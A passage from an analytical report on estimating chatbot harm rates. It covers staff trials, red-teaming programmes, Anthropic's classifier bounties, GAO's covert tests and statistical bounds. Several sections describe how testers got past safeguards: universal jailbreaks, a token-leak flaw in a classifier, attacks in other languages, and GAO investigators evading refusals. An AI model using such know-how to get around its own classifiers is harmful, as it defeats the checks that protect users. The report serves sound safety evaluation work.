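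An open call for volunteers tends to attract people who like the product and understand how it works. Selecting staff at random, including those in sales, warehouses and reception, and giving them paid time would partly correct this bias. Google also recruits testers through its Employee Resource Groups, associations of staff who share a background or identity. In 2022 it had 423 other volunteers in 98 offices who advised on its AI principles and stress-tested products for fairness and other harms. These testers are more likely to recognise an insult like LaMDA's remark about a Brillo pad. Google concedes that the test cases people write can still lack diversity, so some failures may be found only after deployment.

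However a company chooses employees for a trial, none will be children, and few will be new to computers or hold a grudge against the company. Meta's rules for romantic conversations with children, for example, concerned users who would never be in a staff trial. Employees can pretend to be 13, but they will write what an adult imagines a 13-year-old would write.

Language is easier to fix. Google fine-tuned and tested LaMDA only on English conversations, and BlenderBot 3 was an English-speaking chatbot. An international company employs speakers of many languages, but most will use English in a work tool unless asked not to. The developer can assign sessions in each language it plans to support, if it has graders who can judge them. It will still miss languages that no employee speaks, and it may miss dialects, because people who speak a dialect at home often write the standard language at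 work.

The most important choice may be whether to invite employees to provoke the chatbot. Meta's ban on provocation did not stop the public, but it would probably stop employees, who could lose their jobs for breaking it. That would remove the kind of conversation that produced most of BlenderBot 3's inappropriate replies. It would be better to ask employees to use the chatbot normally in some sessions and provoke it in others, and to record which kind they are starting. Google gave LaMDA's testers separate instructions in this way. Labelling sessions in advance also avoids the need for an arbitrary cutoff like Meta's 5 per cent.

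With separate rates for adversarial and other conversations, the developer can forecast the overall rate for any mix of users. If a staff trial had reproduced BlenderBot 3's two rates exactly, and Meta had expected 10 per cent of replies to go to adversarial conversations, it would have forecast an overall rate of 0.77 per cent. The actual share was 28.9 per cent, which gave an overall rate of 1.1 per cent. Employees can help to estimate the two rates but not the share, which depends on who uses the chatbot after launch. They may also give up sooner than a hostile stranger would, which would make the estimated adversarial rate too low.

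Employees will also hold back if they think a manager might read what they type, whether they want to test a racist joke or ask about depression. A company can give each participant a pseudonym, keep the list of names outside the management chain and promise in writing not to use the logs for discipline. Some people will not believe the promise, especially if they are using a company laptop.

The pseudonym should stay the same throughout the trial, because the developer can learn more from a person's whole record than from any single message. Shuster and colleagues describe a test in which half the people supplying training data were trolls. A model trained in the ordinary way had an error rate of 31 per cent. The best method that judged examples one at a time reduced this to 19 per cent, and a method that also considered each user's other examples reduced it to 12 per cent. If employees'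 feedback will train the next version, the developer needs some protection of this kind, because it has asked some of them to behave badly.

The log should contain each full conversation, the model version, the system prompt, the classifier scores and the text of every blocked reply. The company should also send a random sample of conversations to paid raters. Meta's results support using raters. A model trained on about 23,000 rater labels recognised good replies with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for one trained on about 94,000 user reactions. Meta's data cover only users who agreed to share their conversations, and nobody knows whether hostile users were more or less likely to agree. Logging every conversation avoids this problem. But employees who know that the company records everything may take their private questions to another chatbot, which would leave the trial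 with too few conversations about health, religion or relationships.

The interface can also change behaviour, so employees should use the version that the public will get. Xu and colleagues note that most people behaved well in LIGHT, an earlier text game that scored them on how well they played their characters. They also found that giving BlenderBot a friendly face encouraged friendlier conversations. The same people might therefore send a different mix of messages through a bare test window inside a company's software.

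What a trial reveals depends on the length of both the conversations and the trial itself. The conversations that Thoppilan and colleagues collected for safety training had to last 5 to 10 turns. BlenderBot 3's public conversations averaged 23 messages, counting both sides, and the adversarial ones averaged 25. Harm that builds up gradually may not appear in short conversations, such as the failures on self-harm that Anthropic found in long conversations with Fable 5.1. A trial of several months also gives the novelty time to wear off, so employees stop showing the chatbot to colleagues and start relying on it.

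In a long trial, the developer will want to repair faults as employees find them, which creates the same problem that makes Google's claim about LaMDA hard to assess. The developer can make repairs for most of the trial, then freeze the model, the instructions and the filters for the last few weeks and estimate the rate from those weeks alone. Even then, the trial will lack some of the conversations that press coverage brought to BlenderBot 3, including the many about Meta and its chief executive, whom few Meta employees would discuss frankly in a system that their employer records.

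## Attacking the chatbot with employees, invited outsiders and the public

Red-teamers pick a harm, spend hours or weeks trying to make the chatbot produce it, and report what they find to people who can fix it. They may be employees, paid specialists or members of the public. An employee who spends ten minutes trying to make the chatbot say something racist will find only the faults that are easiest to find. The testers' skill therefore limits how accurate the adversarial rate in a developer's forecast can be.

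### From choosing the harms to retesting the fix

A red team needs goals specific enough that it can tell when it has reached them. A usable goal describes an output, such as a leaflet against an ethnic group that someone could print unchanged, or a ranking of job applicants by ethnicity. "Test for racism" is too vague. The choice of goals also affects the result. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic paid outsiders to extract answers to ten questions about weapons. They counted more than 30 successful reports for the easiest question and four for the hardest, and they advise choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

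The developer also has to decide how much to direct the testers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) gave testers a few example topics and otherwise let them choose their own. The attacks were varied, but none involved computer code, although the models had been trained on code. A fixed list could have covered code but would probably have discouraged unexpected attacks, so it makes sense to run some sessions from a list and leave the others open.

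Testers should attack the product in the same form the public will get. When one of Anthropic's outside testers seemed to have completely defeated the classifiers, the company found an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the classifier had flagged the reply. The classifier had worked, so testing it alone would have missed the error.

Testers write down what they intend to try, hold the conversation and rate their own success. Ganguli and colleagues showed their testers two candidate replies at each turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one. This gave every attack two chances to succeed and produced pairs of replies that the team could use for safety fine-tuning. Other people then have to check the ratings. On a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement between the attacker and three reviewers was only 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement) when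 success was rated on a five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no.

The work can also harm the testers. Ganguli and colleagues warned their testers about the content, let them avoid topics they could not tolerate, and gave reviewers a preview so that they could skip a conversation. Most reported little distress. But these people had chosen the task, and an employee may find it hard to refuse, especially a Black employee asked to check the chatbot for anti-Black replies.

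Suppose a tester gets the chatbot to write the racist leaflet, and the developer retrains its output classifier to block it. Repeating the original attack shows only whether the fix works for that one case. The team should also try reworded versions and other ethnic groups, and check that the classifier still lets through a history teacher's questions about propaganda. New testers should then try to get around the fix. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers stopped more of the stored attacks than the version the testers had faced, but they caution that the testers had not designed those attacks to beat the improved version. Hiring new testers costs far more than replaying old attacks, so a hurried team is likely to skip it.

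### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic tested models far weaker than current ones, but few companies have published as much about such an exercise. The team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. It compared four types of model at each size.

| Type of model | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
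| Plain language model | 5,152 | No clear change with size |
| Plain model shown examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies | 21,957 | Hardly any harder to attack than the plain model |
| Model that writes 16 replies and keeps the least harmful | 3,981 | Hardest to attack overall, at every size |
| Model fine-tuned on people's preferences | 7,871 | Harder to attack as size grew |

The testers rated about 35 per cent of their attacks as successful. The third type of model, like LaMDA, discarded its worst candidate responses. It tended to stay harmless by being evasive, so the exercise probably overstates how good a product it would be.

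The second row contradicted Anthropic's earlier research, in which the same examples had made models clearly less toxic. That research used fixed sentence openings from the web, whereas the crowdworkers could adapt to each reply. Anthropic's 2026 results for claude.ai's standing instructions came from fixed messages and a simulated user, so they may overstate how much the instructions help against a determined person. The instructions surely help somewhat, because current models follow instructions much better.

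The number of attacks overstates their variety. About 50 of the crowdworkers made 80 per cent of the attacks, and some, who were paid by the task, sent the same question repeatedly with a word or two changed. In a sample that reviewers labelled, the attacks most often tried to elicit discrimination and hate speech. But of the 115 testers who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white, ten Black, three Asian and one Hispanic, which means that few of them had first-hand knowledge of the prejudice they were trying to provoke.

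Anthropic's own staff also tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that do not appear among the 38,961 attacks. One of them led the fine-tuned model to produce offensive text like that found on 4chan. The employees probably found this route to hateful output, which hundreds of outsiders had missed, because they knew the models well and had no reason to hurry. This is some of the best evidence for in-house testing, though Ganguli and colleagues do not say how many employees took part or how long they spent.

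### Invited testers and the public against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's later work on weapons information comes closest to a controlled comparison between different groups of attackers. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content, which might permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic designed them to prevent "universal jailbreaks", which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field.

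The company first invited 405 people from 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got all ten questions answered, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. In many of the highest-scoring reports, participants had exploited the automated grader more than the classifiers, so the answers were less useful than their scores implied.

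Anthropic then opened a version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another to be a borderline case.

| | Invited testers | Public challenge |
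|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Cleared every question | 0 of 113 reports | 4 people |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The invited testers and the public attacked different systems, so their results don't show that the public found what specialists had missed. The invited testers attacked a prototype that would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on claude.ai. The public apparently faced a system much closer to the later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Public participants could also check immediately whether an answer counted, while most invited testers got one round of feedback and one retry.

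Chance could explain the difference too. If the invited testers had found universal jailbreaks at the public's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have had about a 28 per cent chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. That estimate of their hours is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

The comparison is therefore poor evidence that strangers are better attackers than invited specialists. It is better evidence against testing a strict system in private and then releasing a looser one, since the prototype's clean result did not hold for its more usable successor. The length of the test also matters, because if Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it could have reported no failures in public either.

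### The successor system of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic built next. In further tests of the original design, paid testers had found four methods that got every question answered at half of full detail. Each method took an average of 27 hours' work to find. The company then changed the design in steps and had people attack each version. In the table, a high-risk flaw is a method that got more than five of eight questions answered at half of full detail.

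| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but they found only one flaw in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to establish how much better the system is than the original design. At the original design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards along the way, which makes the two designs harder to compare.

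The drop in false alarms is more certain. When Anthropic ran the final system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, it flagged 0.05 per cent of them. The prototype was too strict to use, but the final system is accurate enough, and cheap enough to run, for a developer to test the same settings that it will release.

The paid testers also found no universal jailbreaks in the third system in the table. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This supports bringing in other attackers more strongly than the public challenge does, because this system did not become less strict between the tests.

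### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is usually a language model that writes attacks, or a program that alters known ones in thousands of ways. It is good for measuring improvement because it can send the same attacks to every version of a chatbot, whereas people get bored or learn from earlier attempts. In Anthropic's automated test, attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time on a Claude model without classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them.

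The same test was poor at ruling out failure. No single automated method got answers to all ten questions about chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. But a team of two people found a universal jailbreak within a week of the public challenge's opening. Automated attackers mostly recombine known methods. Anthropic included some new methods, but people can change their whole plan after seeing a partial success.

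Anthropic paid $95,000 for the invited programme and $55,000 in prizes for the public challenge. An automated run at the same scale would probably cost far less. It makes sense to run automated attacks on every new version and bring in people for major releases, giving them the automated tools too. The experts who broke the third system used such tools.

### What carries over to racist replies

Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks, which work on all the questions, as full successes because an attacker who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. He is plainly right about racist replies, since one screenshot can do the damage. Anthropic counted 339 people in its public challenge. All of them got past the first question, perhaps because Anthropic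 counted only those who did, and four got past the last. For a developer worried about racism, 339 is the more relevant figure.

Two of Anthropic's reassurances also don't apply to offensive text. The first is that its demonstration made attacks easier than they would be in reality, because the automated grader confirmed each success, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to test the instructions. But anyone can see at once whether a chatbot has produced a slur. The second is that attacks that evade the classifiers tend to make the model less capable. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent. Errors can ruin a chemical procedure, but they don't stop a paragraph from being racist.

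The advantage of reading a reply together with the conversation probably carries over. Doing so roughly halved the rate of high-risk flaws, and some racism is visible only in context, as with Google's advice to people alone with an African. The final system also combines an ordinary classifier with a simple detector that uses the chatbot's internal activity, and the benefit of this should carry over too. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of these two were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, and that combining them stopped more attacks.

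Some of the benefit of separate classifiers against determined attackers may carry over to hateful output. On a sample of the invited testers' prompts, ordinary safety training lowered the attacks' success rate only from about 16 to 14 per cent. An input classifier cut it to 2 per cent, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5 per cent. But a hate classifier tuned to block as much would probably raise many more false alarms, because hate is harder to define.

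### Languages and cultures that an in-house team misses

Anthropic could specify its questions about weapons in advance, in English, and expect them to mean the same thing everywhere, but prejudice varies much more from place to place. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias. Participants from nine Asian countries tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, in English and in regional languages.

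Participants obtained biased replies in both English and regional languages, with regional languages accounting for the larger share. That share also depends on how many attempts people made in each language, so it does not establish that the models were more biased in the regional ones. Still, an English-only test would have missed many of the biased replies.

Translating an English test would not fully solve this. A translated test keeps the American categories of the original and may include nothing about caste or migrant workers from a neighbouring country. An in-house team in California reading a biased reply in translation may also mistake it for a harmless remark about someone's village. The matched prompts that exposed Google's warnings about nationalities would help, but someone has to know which groups, names and insults to include.

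Language also affects other safeguards. At a two-day exercise run by Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST in October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the protections of several AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when people asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

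### Covert tests by the US government

Developers running a bounty programme choose when outsiders may try to get harmful outputs from their chatbot, and they know to expect the attempts. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, opened accounts without warning the developers and tried to obtain plans for attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four provided information that could help someone carry out an attack.

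GAO gave two of the chatbots a scenario with a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two a scenario with an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot produced usable information in less than 12 hours. Safeguards intervened in every case, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators got past them with methods GAO describes as common. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

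The tests have clear limits. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' replies. GAO agreed with Anthropic that its own trials were too few for statistical significance or for comparing the four products. GAO also had no control group using an ordinary search engine, so the tests do not measure how much the chatbots helped. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions replies with inaccurate maps and an attack date on which the supposed event was not taking place.

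OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and said that three fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. By that count, fewer than 1 per cent of the replies were harmful, even though every request came from someone with a hostile purpose. Yet GAO maintains that ChatGPT gave it information usable in an attack. Either OpenAI's policies were too lenient about some of the other replies, or the three bad ones were enough when combined with harmless ones. An attacker can therefore succeed completely even when the rate of harmful outputs is low, so a developer should also report how many attackers reached their goal.

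OpenAI then replayed the requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones that had led to the three bad replies. This retest was easier to pass than a new round of attacks, because the investigators had chosen each request in response to an older model's answers. Against GPT-6 Astra, they would have tried something else after the first refusal.

SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, replied that its moderation varies by account, and that it considered the paid American accounts GAO had used lower risk than free or foreign ones. Such differences could also distort an internal trial. Employees will face weaker filters than the public if the company classes staff accounts as trusted, or stronger ones if it adds filters for the trial. Red-teamers should use ordinary accounts of every type the company plans to offer.

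The companies' own testers may have missed the weaknesses found in the GAO tests, or some companies may have known about them and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the companies do not publish full lists of what their testers found before release.

### Whether in-house testing is enough

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that developers need a regular way to receive fault reports from outsiders, as software companies have for security flaws. They propose a standard reporting form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and legal protection for people who test in good faith. They also want a way to share reports with other developers, since a fault in one model often exists in others.

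Testers need legal protection because attacking a chatbot usually breaks its terms of use, and they can lose the accounts they need for testing. One of the four companies suspended a GAO investigator's account after the tests ended. A suspension matters little to a federal agency, but an academic whose research depends on the account has a reason to stay quiet. The problem for paid testers is that the developer chooses the questions, the rewards and what to publish.

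Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical about red-teaming itself. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they compare published exercises and find that these differ widely in purpose, testers, the version tested and what happens to the results. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed its chatbot. The paper warns that such exercises can become "security theater", a show of safety without much protection, and suggests disclosing who tested what, for how long, and with what result.

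By that standard, Ganguli and colleagues' exercise does well, because Anthropic published the attacks along with the methods. The researchers acknowledged that most organisations have strong reasons not to share such findings, which can be embarrassing. Governments also have reasons to withhold them. NIST never published a report on its exercise, and people familiar with the matter attributed this to fear of a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

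Supporters of confidential testing reply that employees can do things outsiders should not, such as switching off one moderation layer at a time, inspecting classifier scores, and reading dangerous answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic used such a model to decide how detailed a harmful answer would be, but gave its invited testers only questions that were not hazardous. GAO similarly withheld its prompts and methods.

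This is a good argument for keeping some tests secret, at least those about weapons, but it is much weaker for tests about racism. Publishing a list of prompts that produce racist job advice could help a few trolls, but it could not help anyone build a bomb, and it would let other developers check their own models. Most of those prompts would be ordinary requests with a name or a dialect changed.

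A developer can also use outside testers without giving up confidentiality. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research group FAR.AI tested versions of Anthropic's new classifiers before the company described them publicly. A developer can give a few outsiders the same access as employees under contract, including the scores and the blocked replies, and let them publish their findings after it has had time to fix the problems. It could include people who speak languages and belong to groups missing from its own staff.

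GAO's earlier report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that even developers that test heavily recognised that their models could still be vulnerable to attack or produce biased output, despite continuous monitoring after release. Under the internal-only plan, it still makes sense for employees to attack the chatbot first. But a developer that stops there will not know how many faults they missed. The cheapest way to estimate this is to let a small group of outsiders attack the same frozen version and count the faults that employees had not found.

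## Calculating what a clean internal test proves

Suppose employees use the frozen version for several weeks and the graders find no harmful replies. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily be absent from a limited number of conversations. A short calculation gives the highest rate the developer still has to take seriously.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that a conversation contains a harmful reply, and suppose that conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. The probability that *n* conversations are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate at which a clean result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies

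(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. Doctors have used it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading about operations with a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a complication can rule out only risks above about 3 per cent.

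Suppose 5,000 employees hold 20 conversations each with the chatbot, and all 100,000 conversations are clean. The upper bound is 3/100,000, or 0.003 per cent. If the public holds a million conversations a day, up to 30 a day could contain a harmful reply. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the trial can't show that. To lower the bound to one a day, the company would need 3 million clean conversations, or 600 from each employee.

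One harmful conversation in the trial would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 47 a day. A trial with no failures therefore supports only a moderately stronger claim than a trial with one.

### Repeated conversations and missed failures

The figure of 30 a day depends on all 100,000 conversations being independent, which they won't be. An employee who asks for help with spreadsheets 20 times has mostly repeated one test. If each person's conversations are so alike that only 5,000 of the total count as independent, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent, which is up to 600 harmful conversations a day.

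The number of conversations that count as independent probably lies between those extremes. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing the total number of conversations by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable).

| Similarity (*ρ*) | Conversations that count | Upper bound | Harmful conversations a day |
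|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 0.1 | 34,500 | 0.009% | 87 |
| 0.5 | 9,500 | 0.03% | 315 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |

A clean trial has no harmful replies from which to estimate *ρ*, so the developer would have to estimate it from something more common, such as mild policy breaches or high classifier scores, and hope that racist replies cluster similarly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns that the correction is only approximate and recommends publishing both the simple bound and one calculated from a model of the clustering.

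Clustering also affects tests that give the chatbot the same prompt several times. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. The company sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts (1.2 per cent) at least one reply was worse than a standard refusal. The report does not give enough detail to determine how many of the 1,640 replies were bad. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate per reply could be as low as 0.24 per cent.

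The rule also assumes that the graders would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for events. If graders caught 80 per cent of harmful conversations, the bound for 100,000 independent conversations would rise from 30 to about 38 harmful ones a day. If the company relied on a report button, and employees used it as rarely as BlenderBot 3's users did, the bound would be at least 600.

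A developer can also apply the rule to part of the trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug-safety staff doing this for patients of a particular age or sex. If 100 of the 5,000 employees chat in Arabic, their 2,000 clean conversations give an upper bound of 0.15 per cent for Arabic, 50 times the overall figure.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

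An upper bound of 3/*n* rules out a rate slightly above it but not one slightly below it, although the evidence against the two is almost the same. Kaur instead compares two possible rates and calculates how far a result should shift the odds between them.

Suppose a developer thinks that the chatbot gives a harmful reply to either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of test prompts. A clean reply has a probability of 0.99 under the higher rate and 0.995 under the lower one. Each clean reply therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After *n* clean replies, the multiplier is

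((1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.005))ⁿ

This is the likelihood ratio. A value of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and values closer to zero are stronger evidence for the lower rate. With 138 clean prompts the ratio is 0.5, so even odds become two to one in favor of the lower rate.

The same test is much weaker for rarer harms. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, 520 clean prompts (the size of AdvBench) give a likelihood ratio of only 0.77. A developer who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 43.5 per cent probability. Halving the odds would take 1,386 clean prompts.

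These results partly reflect Kaur's choice to compare rates that differ by a factor of two, which are hard to tell apart. But a small test is still weak evidence when the rates are further apart. With 520 clean prompts, the ratio for 0.1 against 0.001 per cent is still 0.60.

Independence again makes a large difference for the 5,000 employees. If the true rate is either 0.003 or 0.0015 per cent, 100,000 independent clean conversations give a ratio of 0.22, which is useful evidence. If only 5,000 of them count as independent, the ratio is 0.93, and the developer has learned almost nothing about which rate is true.

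The ratio a company needs depends on how much worse it considers an unsafe release than an unnecessary delay. If it starts from even odds and considers the release 100 times as bad, it needs a ratio of 0.01. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 1 per cent in favour of 0.5 per cent at this ratio takes 915 clean prompts, while ruling out 0.01 per cent in favour of 0.005 per cent takes 92,097.

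### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

One harmful reply among the 520 also shifts the odds, and its effect depends on how many failures the developer expected. The next table gives both likelihood ratios, calculated with Kaur's formulas. Values above 1 favour the higher rate.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
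| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

In the top row, even one failure favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1 per cent would have produced about five failures. In the bottom row, a test with no failures is almost no evidence either way, while one failure almost doubles the odds of the higher rate.

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.69/*n*, or 0.13 per cent for 520 prompts. Below that rate, the failure is stronger evidence. For 100,000 independent conversations, the rate falls to about 0.0007 per cent, so a clean result from a large trial is meaningful for much rarer harms.

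If testers can reproduce a failure, they have proved that the chatbot is capable of it and have something to repair, a benefit that these ratios do not measure. No number of clean conversations can prove that the chatbot is incapable of a failure.

### Why an attack's success rate is not enough

Red-teamers often choose attacks that have succeeded against many chatbots. When a chatbot resists such an attack, the strength of the evidence that it is safe depends on how often the attack succeeds against acceptable chatbots as well as bad ones. Let *q*₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds against a chatbot with an unacceptable fault, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the attack fails, the odds that the chatbot has the fault are multiplied by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

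| Success against a bad chatbot | Success against an acceptable one | Likelihood ratio if the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

All three attacks succeed 90 per cent of the time against bad chatbots, but only the one in the top row is a good test. One failed attempt with it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the harmful-output rates being compared are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. An attack like the one in the bottom row might ask for a quotation from a racist speech, with a grader that counts any quotation as harmful. Nearly every chatbot would comply, including the acceptable ones.

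To measure *q*₁, the developer needs a chatbot it knows is bad, such as its own model before safety fine-tuning. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks on them succeed. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a chatbot that everyone agrees is acceptable.

The developer also has to count whole campaigns instead of messages. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. By that standard, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final classifier system amount to far fewer independent trials.

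Success rates from different tests may not measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to judging one drug by survival after two years and another by survival after three. An attack that works on 5 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of working at least once in 50, so two teams could report 5 per cent and 92 per cent for the same attack on the same chatbot.

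### Estimating failures too rare to see

A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that got a harmless reply in the trial may get a harmful one later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply, but 74 per cent got at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

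Grading errors may explain part of that rise. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag about 63 per cent of the requests through those errors alone. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader is fallible.

They also found that rewording a request could change the probability of harm enormously. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in 8 million to answer a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28 per cent. A trial in which one employee asked the original question once would have missed this.

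Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift the sampling towards unfinished replies that seem likely to turn harmful.

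A developer that has a probability of harm for each test prompt can try to forecast what will happen with far more prompts than it tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take the test prompts with the highest probabilities, convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. The highest scores often lie close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to rarer prompts.

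Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably produce no harmful replies. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability of a harmful reply. The worst prompt in 10,000 would therefore have a chance of about 3 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 18 per cent.

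Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, which another model had written. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72 per cent across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72 per cent of the time.

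That is impressive for failures nobody had yet seen, but a factor of ten could mean 300 harmful conversations a day instead of 30. Most of the tests also measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling and grading whole replies cost too much. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. A forecast based on the 100,000 staff conversations would reach that limit at 100 million public conversations, or after 100 days at a million a day.

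The method assumes that test prompts and public prompts come from the same distribution. Even then, the test can miss a rare kind of prompt that behaves differently from the rest. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on real user messages marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

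These results probably differ from Jones and colleagues' because of the prompts. Theirs came from one model following the same instructions repeatedly, so they were fairly uniform. Real people's messages vary much more, and a few can be of a kind that a small sample lacks. Tay's "repeat after me" game was a failure of this sort, since a trend fitted to any amount of ordinary chat would not have predicted it.

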